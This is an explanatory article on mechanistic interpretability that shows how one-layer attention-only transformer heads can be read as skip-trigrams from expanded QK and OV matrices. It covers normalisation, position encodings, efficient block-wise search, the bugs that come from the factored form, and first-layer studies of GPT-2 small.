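# Reading attention heads as skip-trigrams, and why their vocabulary-sized matrices are hard to interpret

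## What a skip-trigram is and how an attention head produces one

A skip-trigram is a pattern of three pieces of text, written [source] … [destination] → [output], in which any amount of other text may separate the first piece from the other two. For example, "keep … in → mind" means that if a sentence contains "keep" and has just reached "in", the next word is more likely to be "mind". Skip-trigrams matter in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a neural network to work out what the network computes. For one very simple family of language models, researchers can multiply those numbers out into tables and look up skip-trigrams in them, without running the model on any text.

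The method comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 paper by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They adapted the name from "skip-gram", a term in earlier work on representing words as vectors. They studied the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A standard transformer alternates attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, with MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process each position separately. Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The remaining model is simple enough to write as a short equation. The skip-trigram reading applies to the version with a single attention layer.

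### From text to a prediction

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units that the model takes as input and predicts. A token can be a word, a word fragment, a punctuation mark or a run of spaces. The full list of tokens is called the vocabulary, and it had about 50,000 entries in the original study. A table over tokens does not correspond exactly to a table over words, because a less common word such as "Ralph" is often one token when a space precedes it but two tokens ("R" and "alph") when none does.

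The model represents each token as a vector, i.e. a list of numbers. A token usually starts as a one-hot vector $t$, which has one slot per vocabulary entry, with a 1 in the token's slot and 0 in all the others. Multiplying the embedding matrix $W_E$ by $t$ picks out one column of $W_E$. That column is the token's embedding, which is much shorter than $t$ and has 768 numbers in the typical model of Elhage and colleagues.

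The residual stream is the vector that each position carries through the model, and it starts as the embedding. Each layer changes the stream only by computing something from its current contents and adding the result. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) bases its whole account of the architecture on this property, because it makes the final vector the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the components.

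At the end the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the residual stream at the current position into one score for each vocabulary entry. These scores are the logits. Softmax then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_m e^{\ell_m}}$$

Here $\ell_k$ is the logit of token $k$. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels. Raising one token's logit by $a$ multiplies the ratio of its probability to any other token's by $e^a$. Raising it by 1 therefore multiplies the ratio by about 2.7, whatever the logits were before.

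### The model with no layers

Suppose nothing at all stands between the embedding and the unembedding. The result is still a language model, though a poor one, and its equation is

$$T = W_U W_E$$

The product is a square table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each token's column lists the logits for every token that could come next. Since no component moves information between positions, the prediction can depend only on the current token. Such a table is called a bigram table, where a bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens.

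The best such table would have in each entry the logarithm of $P(k \mid b)$, the probability that token $k$ follows token $b$. Softmax exponentiates these logarithms, and since the results already sum to one, the model would output the true bigram probabilities. Training therefore pushes $W_U W_E$ towards these logarithms. The model can only approximate them, because everything has to pass through 768 dimensions. As the product of two much thinner matrices, $W_U W_E$ has low rank, so its 2.5 billion entries cannot all vary independently.

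*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) gives a small example. Each training sequence names two people, repeats one of the names, and ends in a separator token. The model must then predict the name that occurred only once. The vocabulary consists of six names and two markers. A model with no layers predicts from the separator alone, so no setting of its weights can do better than guessing evenly among the six names. It assigned each name a probability of about 16.7%.

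The product $W_U W_E$ also appears in every larger transformer, where it describes the direct path from the current token's embedding to the logits. It no longer matches the bigram statistics exactly in these models, because other components predict part of them too. Elhage and colleagues describe what remains as a kind of residual, often made up of pairs that no general grammatical rule covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". In models with MLP layers, the first MLP layer is a better place to look for bigram predictions than the direct path. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched trained language models of up to a billion parameters for small sets of weights that produce bigram predictions. The sets they found sometimes contained less than 0.2% of the parameters, and most of the weights were in the first MLP layer.

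### What an attention head computes

To use anything earlier than the current token, a model needs attention. An attention layer contains several heads, typically twelve in the original study, which work in parallel and each add their own output to the residual stream. Each head has four weight matrices: $W_Q$ (query), $W_K$ (key), $W_V$ (value) and $W_O$ (output). The current token is the destination. The earlier tokens are the sources, and the destination also counts as a source for itself. Writing $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, the head goes through these steps:

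1. It computes a query vector $W_Q x_i$ at the destination and a key vector $W_K x_j$ at every source. The dot product of query and key is the attention score for that source.
2. It applies softmax to the scores of all the sources. The results are the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and add to one.
3. It computes a value vector $W_V x_j$ at every source, averages these vectors using the attention weights, multiplies the average by $W_O$, and adds the product to the residual stream at the destination.

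Most implementations also divide the scores by the square root of the head's dimension before the softmax, as in Ferrando and colleagues' formula. This divisor is a fixed number, so we can fold it into $W_Q$ and omit it from the formula.

The four matrices act only in pairs. The attention score is $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$, which depends on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through their product $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$. The head then adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the stream, and this sum depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$ only through $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. Running a model with these products would be very slow, as Elhage and colleagues point out, but they are better for reading the weights. Rotating all the query and key vectors together changes the individual numbers in $W_Q$ without changing any score or $W_{QK}$, so those numbers have no fixed meaning on their own.

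### Expanding the model into paths

The one-layer model now takes two lines. After the attention layer, the residual stream at position $i$ is the token's own embedding plus the contribution of each head $h$:

$$W_E t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

Multiplying by the unembedding gives the logits:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, \left(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\right) t_j$$

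Elhage and colleagues call this step the path expansion trick. A model that began as a product of layers has become a sum in which every term is one route from tokens to logits. With twelve heads there are thirteen terms: the direct path, which is the bigram table of the zero-layer model, and one term per head. (The paper writes the same sum more compactly with tensor products, which keep "mixing positions" and "transforming each vector" apart in the notation.)

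The attention weights in that equation come from a table as well. In a one-layer model the heads read the embeddings directly, so the score between destination $i$ and source $j$ is

$$s^h_{ij} = t_i^T \left(W_E^T W^h_{QK} W_E\right) t_j$$

Each bracket contains a matrix with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. In the expanded QK matrix, $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$, rows correspond to destination tokens, columns to source tokens, and entries are attention scores. In the expanded OV matrix, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, rows correspond to output tokens, columns to source tokens, and each entry is the change in the output token's logit when the head attends only to the source token. The sizes below are for the typical model in the original study, which has twelve heads of 64 dimensions each.

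| Matrix | Role | Shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $W_E$ | token to embedding | 768 × 50,000 |
| $W_U$ | residual stream to logits | 50,000 × 768 |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | residual stream to query, key, value | 64 × 768 each |
| $W_O$ | weighted values back to residual stream | 768 × 64 |
| $W_{QK}$, $W_{OV}$ | the pairs, multiplied out | 768 × 768 each |
| $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$ | expanded QK matrix | 50,000 × 50,000 |
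| $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ | expanded OV matrix | 50,000 × 50,000 |

Authors differ in how they orient these tables. Ferrando and colleagues treat embeddings as rows, so their OV table is $W_E W_{OV} W_U$, with a row for each source token instead of the column used here.

The equations leave out some details of real transformers. Bias terms can be left out safely, since an extra dimension that always equals one can simulate them. Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream whenever a layer reads from it, is harder to handle. At the input to the attention layer, one can apply it to each embedding in advance and then ignore it. Before the unembedding, it leaves a scaling factor that varies with the text and multiplies all thirteen terms alike. The equations also leave out position. In the original models, a positional signal enters just before $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so it can change attention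 scores but never reaches the OV side. Some heads in those models attend mainly by position, for instance to the previous token, and a table of token-to-token scores omits most of what determines their attention.

### Where the destination token acts, and where it does not

In a head's term of the logit equation, $t_j$ is one-hot, so multiplying the expanded OV matrix by it selects the source token's column. The head's contribution from that source is this column times the number $A_{ij}$. The destination token affects only $A_{ij}$, so it can scale the source's effect on the logits but cannot change the relative sizes of the changes. If a head's OV column for "keep" raises "mind" twice as much as it raises "going", it does so whether the destination is "in", "at" or any other token. Two destinations that give "keep" the same attention weight get identical logit changes from it.

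So a skip-trigram is a pair of entries: an attention score for the source and destination, and a logit change for the source and output. Both have to be favourable. A high score with an empty OV column moves no logits, and a large OV entry is idle if the head never attends to the source. Later work uses the same pairing. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, look for rules such as "[Canadian city] … speaks → English" in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and they credit the idea to the 2021 paper. One of their examples from the first layer consists almost entirely of the pattern "If … then". "If" has the top value score among the source tokens, 0.139, and " then" has the top attention score towards it, 0.132. (The output in their rules is a feature, a direction in the model's internal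 activations, where the original method has a single next token.)

The equation also shows which part of the model is linear. In a thought experiment, Elhage and colleagues run the model twice on the same text, recording every attention weight on the first run and substituting the recorded weights on the second. Every $A_{ij}$ is then a constant, and the logits are a linear function of the one-hot tokens, given by a fixed matrix for the direct path plus fixed multiples of each head's OV matrix. Without fixed attention weights, the model is nonlinear, because each attention score is a product of a destination part and a source part (it is bilinear), and softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum. Layer normalisation aside, all of the nonlinearity in a one-layer attention-only model therefore comes from computing the attention weights. This justifies studying the two tables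 separately, but the QK side is still nonlinear, and a reading that treats attention as fixed holds only for texts that produce those attention weights.

Adhikari's small trained models show the separation between where a head attends and what it copies. With one attention head, the model's probabilities changed from one in six for every name to about one half for each of the two names in the sequence. In the OV matrix, each name strongly raised its own logit and slightly lowered the logits of the other names. The separator attended about equally to the two names at the start of the sequence, so the head copied both without distinguishing which had occurred twice. The OV matrix contained the right copying rule, and the model failed because of where the head attended.

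### A toy head

This example uses a head small enough to work through by hand. Its sources are "keep", "the" and a start token, a special marker that opens every text. Real heads often attend to the start token when no other source matches, and it then usually contributes little. We assume that position has no effect and that the destination's attention to itself is negligible.

On the OV side, "keep" adds 2 each to the logits of "mind" and "bay" at full attention. The other sources add nothing to any logit. The QK side has two destinations, "in" and "at", with the scores below.

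| Destination | Score: start | Score: "the" | Score: "keep" | Attention weight on "keep" | Change in the logits of "mind" and "bay" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "in" | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.844 | +1.69 each |
| "at" | 2 | −5 | 4 | 0.881 | +1.76 each |

The last two columns assume that the text so far consists of the start token, "the", "keep" and the destination. When the destination is "in", the exponentials of the three scores are $e^0 = 1$, $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and $e^3 \approx 20.09$, which sum to about 23.80. Dividing each by the sum gives attention weights of 0.042 for the start token, 0.114 for "the" and 0.844 for "keep". The head then adds $0.844 \times 2 \approx 1.69$ to the logits of both "mind" and "bay", which makes each about 5.4 times as likely relative to any word whose logit the head doesn't change.

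The rise in a token's logit is linear in its OV entry but nonlinear in the attention score. If the OV entry for "mind" doubles from 2 to 4, the rise in its logit also doubles, from 1.69 to 3.38. If the OV entry stays at 2 and the attention score from "in" to "keep" doubles from 3 to 6, the attention weight increases only from 0.844 to 0.991, and the rise in the logit goes from 1.69 to 1.98. A higher score cannot push that rise above 2, because the attention weight cannot exceed 1.

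The toy head also has a defect, which follows from the way the destination drops out. English has "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", and the head supports both. But it raises "bay" after "in" by exactly as much as it raises "mind", and it raises "mind" after "at" too. Elhage and colleagues use this very example and report that they see such "bugs" often in their heads. The cause, in their account, is that the head stores a function of three tokens in factored form, something like

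$$f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b)\, f_2(a, c)$$

where $a$ is the source, $b$ the destination and $c$ the output. A free table over all triples would need 50,000³ entries, or 125 trillion. The two expanded matrices have 5 billion between them, and a head generates those from fewer than 200,000 weights of its own together with the embedding and unembedding that all heads share. With so much compression some unwanted triples are bound to come along, and the authors think it probably a good trade for the model overall. Other terms can soften the damage. The direct path may well push "bay" down after "in", for example, though it must then do so in every text that reaches "in", whether or not "keep" came before. Another head with a different split between its two tables can help as well.

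### The original claim

Elhage and colleagues claimed that a one-layer attention-only transformer can be understood as "an ensemble of a bigram model and several 'skip-trigram' models". The bigram model is the direct path. Each head supplies one skip-trigram model, with its expanded QK and OV matrices as the tables, and "ensemble" means that the models' contributions to the logits add up. This accurately describes the terms in the path expansion, but the transformer is not exactly equivalent to a fixed list of independent skip-trigrams, because the sources compete for attention. Elhage and colleagues compare the resulting understanding to having the weights of a very large linear regression, or a very large database that one knows how to query. The algorithm is understood, but nobody can keep all the contents in mind.

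Elhage and colleagues named several obstacles to reading these matrices. The most obvious is size, since one expanded OV matrix has roughly 2.5 billion entries. They expected some matrix decomposition to make the tables easier to read, but had not settled on one. They also warned that the weights of a linear model are hard to interpret when its inputs are correlated. A related problem, which they called fungibility, is that a head may have a weight of zero for a token only because another head already attends to that token and has the same effect, so the zero does not mean that the model ignores the pattern. Scores in the QK matrix are not comparable between different destination tokens, and Elhage and colleagues saw no clearly right way to normalise them. An attention weight also depends on all the source tokens in the text, not only on the pair in question. The most common behaviour they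 found was copying, where a token raises its own probability, but even this was hard to define precisely. A matrix can pass their eigenvalue test for copying and still lower the logits of some of the tokens it supposedly copies.

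## Building the matrices and finding their largest entries

Both expanded matrices are products of a trained model's weights, so a few lines of code can compute them. The formulas leave out three details of real models: the layer normalisation before the attention layer, the divisor inside the softmax, and the position signal. All three affect the numbers in the tables, and normalisation and position can also change which entries are largest.

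### Normalisation and scale

Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. All these steps except the division are linear or constant, so we can fold them into the neighbouring weight matrices. For their skip-trigram tables, Elhage and colleagues did the division in advance, once per token, by normalising every column of $W_E$. The resulting matrix, $\hat{W}_E$, replaces $W_E$ in both tables. The direct path keeps the original $W_E$ because the residual stream carries the unnormalised embedding.

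Skipping this normalisation would distort a search for large entries. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found that in GPT-2 small the numbers in a rare token's embedding vary more than those in a common token's. The rank correlation between a token's count in a large text corpus and the variance of its embedding was −0.63. Normalising made all the embeddings nearly equal in length. Attention scores are proportional to the length of the embedding, so in an unnormalised table rare tokens would tend to have the most extreme scores, even though the model never uses those inflated values.

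We fold the final normalisation's gain into $W_U$ but leave out its divisor, which varies with the text. We can also subtract the mean of each OV column, since adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Each entry is then the change in an output token's logit relative to the average change across the vocabulary.

The scores in the QK table should be divided by $\sqrt{d_\text{head}}$, which is 8 for heads of 64 dimensions. Omitting the division leaves the ranking of the entries unchanged but misstates how strongly the head attends, because softmax exponentiates the scores. In head 7 (counting from 0) of GPT-2 small's first layer, Kamoda and colleagues found token scores between about −35 and 31 before the division. Dividing a score of 31 by 8 gives 3.9, so that source gets about 48 times the attention of a source that scores 0. Without the division, the ratio would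 be 29 trillion.

### What to do about position

The models in the original study add a position vector $p_i$ to the normalised embedding just before multiplying by $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Writing $u_i = \hat{W}_E t_i$ for the normalised embedding at position $i$, and leaving the divisor aside, the attention score from destination $i$ to source $j$ becomes a sum of four terms:

$$(u_i + p_i)^T W_{QK} (u_j + p_j) = u_i^T W_{QK} u_j + u_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^T W_{QK}\, u_j + p_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j$$

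The expanded QK matrix contains only the token-to-token term, $u_i^T W_{QK} u_j$. The term $u_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j$ measures how much the destination token adds to the attention score for position $j$, whatever token is there, and $p_i^T W_{QK}\, u_j$ measures how much the destination's position adds to the score for a particular source token. The last term depends only on positions. Elhage and colleagues' models take texts of up to 2,048 tokens, so this term fits in a 2,048 by 2,048 table of about 4.2 million entries, which is small enough to inspect as a picture.

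The position-to-position term is what lets some heads attend mainly by position, such as one in the original study that attends either to the current token or to the one before it. The position vectors consist of sines and cosines. Take a single pair of coordinates, $p_i = (\cos \omega i, \sin \omega i)$, for some fixed frequency $\omega$. If $W_{QK}$ rotates this pair by the angle $\omega$, it turns $p_j$ into $p_{j+1}$, and the score is

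$$p_i \cdot p_{j+1} = \cos\big(\omega\,(i - j - 1)\big)$$

This is largest at the previous token, $j = i - 1$, for every $i$. Real position vectors contain many such pairs with different frequencies, and adding their cosines gives a sharper peak. Rotating by a different angle would select a different distance.

GPT-2 instead adds a learned position vector to the token embedding before the first normalisation. The score still splits into the same four terms, but the normalising divisor depends on both the token and its position, so the token term is not exactly the same at every position. Position also enters the value vectors, so it affects the OV side too.

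Rotary position encoding, which many recent models use, leaves no single token table at all. The model adds nothing to the embeddings. It rotates each query and key vector by angles proportional to its position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the score is

$$(R_i W_Q u_i)^T (R_j W_K u_j) = u_i^T\, W_Q^T R_{j-i} W_K\, u_j$$

because undoing one rotation and applying another amounts to rotating by the difference. The distance $j - i$ is now inside the matrix. Expanding over the vocabulary gives $\hat{W}_E^T W_Q^T R_{j-i} W_K \hat{W}_E$, which is a different table for every distance. A text of 2,048 tokens allows 2,048 distances, counting zero. One can pick a distance, such as 1 for adjacent tokens, and read that table, but a skip-trigram read from it holds only for that gap. Elhage and colleagues mention that their own positional method avoids this distortion of the QK matrix. The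 OV table has no such problem, because rotary encoding changes only queries and keys.

### Sixty billion entries

One expanded matrix has $50{,}000^2 = 2.5$ billion entries, which take 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. A layer of twelve heads has 24 such matrices, which would take 240 gigabytes.

Nobody has to store them in that form, because each matrix is the product of two thin ones. We can write the expanded QK matrix as

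$$\hat{W}_E^T W_{QK} \hat{W}_E = (W_Q \hat{W}_E)^T (W_K \hat{W}_E)$$

Each bracket on the right contains a matrix with 64 rows and 50,000 columns, one column for each token in the vocabulary. The columns are query vectors in one matrix and key vectors in the other. The expanded OV matrix splits the same way into $W_U W_O$, which is 50,000 by 64, and $W_V \hat{W}_E$, which is 64 by 50,000. Each thin matrix has 3.2 million numbers, so a pair has 6.4 million, about 390 times fewer than the full table.

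| What is in memory | Numbers | Size at four bytes each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One expanded matrix, in full | 2.5 billion | 10 GB |
| Both matrices for 12 heads, in full | 60 billion | 240 GB |
| One expanded matrix, as two thin factors | 6.4 million | 26 MB |
| Both matrices for 12 heads, as thin factors | 154 million | 614 MB |

As a general rule, Elhage and colleagues recommend splitting any chain of matrix products at its narrowest point and keeping the two halves. They say the right algorithm often makes the difference between a painfully slow computation on a GPU and an instant one on a CPU. GPT-2 small has the same proportions, with 768-dimensional embeddings and 64-dimensional heads (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*). Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so each full table has 2.53 billion entries.

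### Searching block by block

With the factors in memory, any single entry costs one dot product of two 64-number vectors. To find the largest entries one still has to compute all 2.5 billion of them, but not all at once:

1. Compute the query and key vectors of all tokens, $W_Q \hat{W}_E$ and $W_K \hat{W}_E$, and divide one of the two matrices by $\sqrt{d_\text{head}}$.
2. Take the key vectors of 1,000 source tokens and multiply them by the query vectors of the whole vocabulary. This gives a block of 50 million scores, which takes up 200 megabytes.
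3. For each of the 1,000 sources, keep the ten highest-scoring destinations. Also compare the block's highest scores with a running list of the highest scores in the whole table, and update that list.
4. Discard the block and continue with the next 1,000 sources. After 50 blocks the search has covered the whole table.

The OV table works the same way, with output tokens in place of destinations. The most negative OV entries are also worth keeping, since they show which outputs the head suppresses. Each entry takes 64 multiplications, so one table takes 160 billion and all 24 tables take just under 4 trillion. A modern graphics processor does that many in seconds.

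The block-by-block search is for finding patterns that nobody thought to look up, so someone who already has a source token in mind can skip it. For the source token "keep", computing the scores of all 50,000 destination tokens takes only 3.2 million multiplications, and computing its effects on all 50,000 output tokens takes another 3.2 million.

### From large entries to skip-trigrams

Since the two entries behind a skip-trigram share a source token, the natural procedure is to fix a source, list its top destinations from the QK table, list its top outputs from the OV table, and combine the lists. Five destinations and five outputs make 25 skip-trigrams. (Ranking destinations in this way compares attention scores that belong to different queries, which is not strictly legitimate.)

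With 50,000 possible sources, a printed listing also needs a rule for choosing which ones to show. Schoeninger (2023), in reading-group notes for the software company Oxen.ai, records the rule behind the full listings that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper. They scored each source token by

$$\max(\text{QK}) \times \max(\text{OV}) \times P(\text{token})^{0.1}$$

where the maxima are the source's highest attention score from any destination and its largest effect on any output, and $P(\text{token})$ is the token's probability. Multiplying the maxima favours sources that are strong in both tables. In the toy head of the previous section, "keep" has a top attention score of 4 and a top output effect of 2, so the product is 8 before the adjustment for frequency. "The" also receives some attention, but it changes no logits, so its product is 0 and the rule leaves it out.

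Because the exponent on the probability is small, a token's frequency affects its score only slightly. Being 1,000 times rarer cuts a token's score by a factor of $1{,}000^{0.1}$, or about 2, so rare words with strong, specific effects can still reach the top of the list. However, the rule is applied to the two tables separately, so it does not test whether the best destination and the best output make sense together.

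### What the 2021 study found

Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models devote a very large part of their capacity to copying. Attending to a source token raises that token's logit and, by less, the logits of similar tokens. The tokens that attend to it are mostly ones it could plausibly follow, so these heads repeat an earlier word only where it would fit. A summary statistic based on eigenvalues classified 10 of the 12 heads in one model as copying heads, and reading the tables by eye led to the same conclusion.

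Some copying looks strange until the reader recognizes the kind of text involved. When the source is "lambda" and the destination is "$\", the head makes another "lambda" more likely, because LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, writes the Greek letter as "$\lambda". Similarly, "nbsp" followed later by ">&" makes another "nbsp" more likely, because web pages encode a non-breaking space as "&nbsp;".

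Some heads do another kind of copying, which helps when a name is split into tokens. " Ralph" is one token when it includes the space before it, but at the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark there is no space, and the name becomes "R" and "alph". Copying " Ralph" exactly would give the wrong continuation after "R". These heads instead attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and make "alph" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found heads that seem to specialise partly in such split words.

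The table below gives more examples that do not involve copying. Elhage and colleagues report the Israel example in the text of their paper, and Schoeninger lists the others from the same paper.

| Skip-trigram | Why it helps |
| --- | --- |
| "Israel" … "K" → "nes" | The Israeli parliament is the Knesset, which the tokenizer splits into pieces. |
| line break with two tabs … line break with one tab → "else", "elif" or "except" | In Python, a return to a smaller indent ends a block, and these keywords often open the next one. |
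| "open" … comma → "r", "w", "rb" or "wb" | Python's `open` function takes a file name and then a code for reading or writing. |
| `<tbody>` … `<` → `td` | On a web page, the body of a table contains cells. |
| "Back" … "and" → "forth" | A fixed phrase. |
| "Past" … "and" → "present" | A fixed phrase. |

Several of these patterns exist only because of how the tokenizer works. The Python example depends on the tokenizer merging runs of whitespace, so that a single token encodes how far a line is indented. A pattern like "Israel … K → nes" means nothing to someone who doesn't know the word "Knesset". For such cases, Elhage and colleagues suggest typing the pieces into a search engine and looking at the suggested completions.

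Elhage and colleagues describe their examples as a curated tour. For the copying examples, they picked source tokens that showed interesting behaviour, then listed the top destinations and outputs for each source, with an ellipsis wherever they skipped some. A curated example therefore shows that the pattern is among the largest entries for its source, but it doesn't show how many sources are as easy to read. The full listings are better evidence on that, because they cover the largest entries in several models without hand-picking. Schoeninger describes much less tidy patterns in the listing for a twelve-head model. One head's entries mostly concern "and", "or" and commas, another's concern verbs and prepositions such as "be", "to", "in" and "over", and a third's are full of capital letters and numbers. He found it fun to guess why a head attends to a given token but hard to pin down the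 exact cause.

### Bugs from the factored form

The listings also contain bugs like the toy head's "keep … in → bay" and "keep … at → mind". The toy head's contributions to the logits, in the text used earlier, form a small table for the source "keep":

| Destination | Rise in "mind" | Rise in "bay" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "in" | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| "at" | 1.76 | 1.76 |

For a fixed source $a$, the factored form $f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$ multiplies one number for the destination $b$ by one number for the output $c$. In a table with a row for each destination and a column for each output, all rows are therefore multiples of the same row. To match English, the table would ideally have large numbers for "in → mind" and "at → bay" and zeros for "in → bay" and "at → mind". Those two rows are not multiples of each other, so a single head cannot produce that table with any weights.

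Changing the numbers to remove a bug also weakens a correct pattern. Suppose training lowers the OV entry for "bay" from 2 to 0. This removes the bug "keep … in → bay", but also the correct pattern "keep … at → bay". If training lowers the attention from "at" instead, it weakens both patterns after "at".

Two heads can avoid the bug. One attends to "keep" only from "in" and raises "mind", and the other attends to "keep" only from "at" and raises "bay", so their summed output raises neither "keep in bay" nor "keep at mind". But this uses two heads for one source token, and a layer has only twelve heads to cover every source token in the vocabulary. A repair through the direct path needs no second head. Lowering the logit of "bay" by 1.69 after every "in" cancels the bug exactly in the example text. In texts without "keep", it makes "bay" about a fifth as likely relative to other words, which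 does little harm if "in bay" is already rare.

A bug in one head's tables therefore may not be a bug in the model's predictions. Elhage and colleagues printed examples of such bugs, which they say they slightly cherry-picked. These include a mix-up involving QCanvas, a class in the Qt programming library, and another involving the words "Lloyd" and "Catherine", which probably come from the name Catherine Lloyd Burns. They did not measure how much these errors worsen the model's predictions, and they left open whether larger models make them too. The tables also don't mark which combinations are bugs, so readers need to know English, or Qt, to identify them.

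### Large entries that do nothing

Even in a single table on its own, the largest entries can be misleading. Because the tables have low rank, raising one entry in training changes others too, whether or not that improves any prediction. Turner, Wu and Batson measured this effect in a real trained model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles mostly by Anthropic's interpretability researchers. They call an entry an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour and exists because everything has to pass through the low-dimensional residual stream.

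The model has one layer with four attention heads and an MLP, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Breaking the MLP into features and then multiplying out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits turned its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million explicit weights.

One example comes from the direct path, which involves no attention. The largest entry for the token "IN", in capitals, raises the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the model's training data. The entry can only make predictions worse, but it persists because it has little effect. Other parts of the model lower "utions" so much that the entry changes the output probabilities about a thousandth as much as the strongest entries for "IN" do. When the researchers sorted the entries by their effect on the output probabilities instead of their size, the top continuations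 were plausible. They were all in capitals, with "T" first and "E", which follows "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE", second.

Sorting by size sometimes works. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights raised the East Asian full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters, as one would expect. But the Transformer Circuits Thread study found useful and harmful weights across the whole range of sizes. Among the entries for "IN", the median size was about a third of the largest, while the median effect was 10,000 times smaller than the largest effect. A list of the largest entries is a good place to look for patterns, but a high position on it is weak evidence that the model relies on the pattern. Ranking weights by their estimated effect is better, but it requires text and so loses part of the appeal of reading weights alone. The researchers estimated each weight's effect from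 about 537 million tokens of training data.

### Reading the first layer of GPT-2

Heads in the first layer of any transformer take their input directly from the embeddings, so their QK matrices expand into token tables exactly as in a one-layer model. In a full-sized model, many later layers also process these heads' outputs, so the OV table gives only the heads' direct effect on the logits. Kamoda and colleagues therefore focused on where the first-layer heads of GPT-2 small attend.

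They were studying detokenization, in which early layers are thought to reassemble words the tokenizer has split. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian". To combine the pieces, some head has to attend from "tarian" back to "Liber", and the QK table should show this.

GPT-2 adds bias terms when it computes queries and keys. The key bias adds the same amount to every score from a given destination, so softmax cancels it and we can drop it. The query bias does matter, because it leaves a term that depends on the source alone. With $e$ for an embedding before the division by its standard deviation, $\sigma$ for that divisor, $b$ for the vector that comes from the query bias, and the other steps of layer normalisation folded into the weights, the score before the division by 8 is

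$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i^T W_{QK} e_j + e_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j + p_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b^T e_j + b^T p_j}{\sigma_j}$$

The token-to-token term is again the expanded QK matrix. Elhage and colleagues normalised the embeddings for their skip-trigrams in the 2021 study, so Kamoda and colleagues are not quite right that earlier work, including that study, left out the effect of layer normalisation. However, GPT-2's position embeddings make the normalisation divisor harder to handle.

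Kamoda and colleagues fixed a destination token and ranked all 50,257 tokens as sources, which avoids comparing scores across queries. For the word ending "iens", the top two sources in head 7 were " sap" and "Al", in that order, which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For "tarian", the top two in head 4 were "Liber" and then " Liber". The same term also links whole words that form names or compounds. In head 7, the top source was " Albert" for " Einstein" and " North" for " Korea", and the top eight for " chloride" included aluminum, copper, vinyl, sodium and platinum.

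These examples are selected, so the researchers also scored each head over the whole vocabulary. They counted how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, and tested whether a destination's frequent predecessors have high attention scores. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is roughly the chance that a token that precedes the destination scores higher than one that doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5. Averaged over all destinations, head 7 reached 0.88, head 11 reached 0.81 and head 6 reached 0.79. Five of the twelve heads were close to 0.5 or below it.

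At least one of the low scores can be explained. Head 1, which scored 0.40, gives its highest attention scores when the source and destination are the same token, and attending from "iens" to an earlier "iens" does not help to assemble "sapiens". The high scores are also limited as evidence of detokenization, because most frequent pairs in ordinary text are whole words, such as "of" and "the", rather than fragments of one word. A high average shows that a head favours likely predecessors in general, which detokenization requires but which could also serve other purposes.

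The position terms make a head favour nearby tokens. Token scores alone would not do this, since " sap" could have occurred hundreds of tokens earlier. The term $b^T p_j / \sigma_j$ rises steadily with the source's position over almost the whole range, and because a destination can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, this favours the most recent ones. The position-to-position term adds a wave that also tends to peak nearby. Kamoda and colleagues ran the model on real text to check what these two terms predict for a destination at position 500. The average attention weights matched the prediction well in head 7 but not in head 1. The position terms predicted that head 1 would attend mostly to the destination itself, but its token scores range so much more widely than its position scores that they override this preference.

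To see whether they had missed anything, the researchers removed one term at a time and measured how much the attention weights changed. The two terms that mix tokens with positions mattered little. The bias towards particular source tokens, $b^T e_j / \sigma_j$, mattered a good deal, but the token-to-token table leaves it out. In head 7, this bias tends to be higher for rarer tokens (its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68), so the head favours rare source tokens whatever the destination is.

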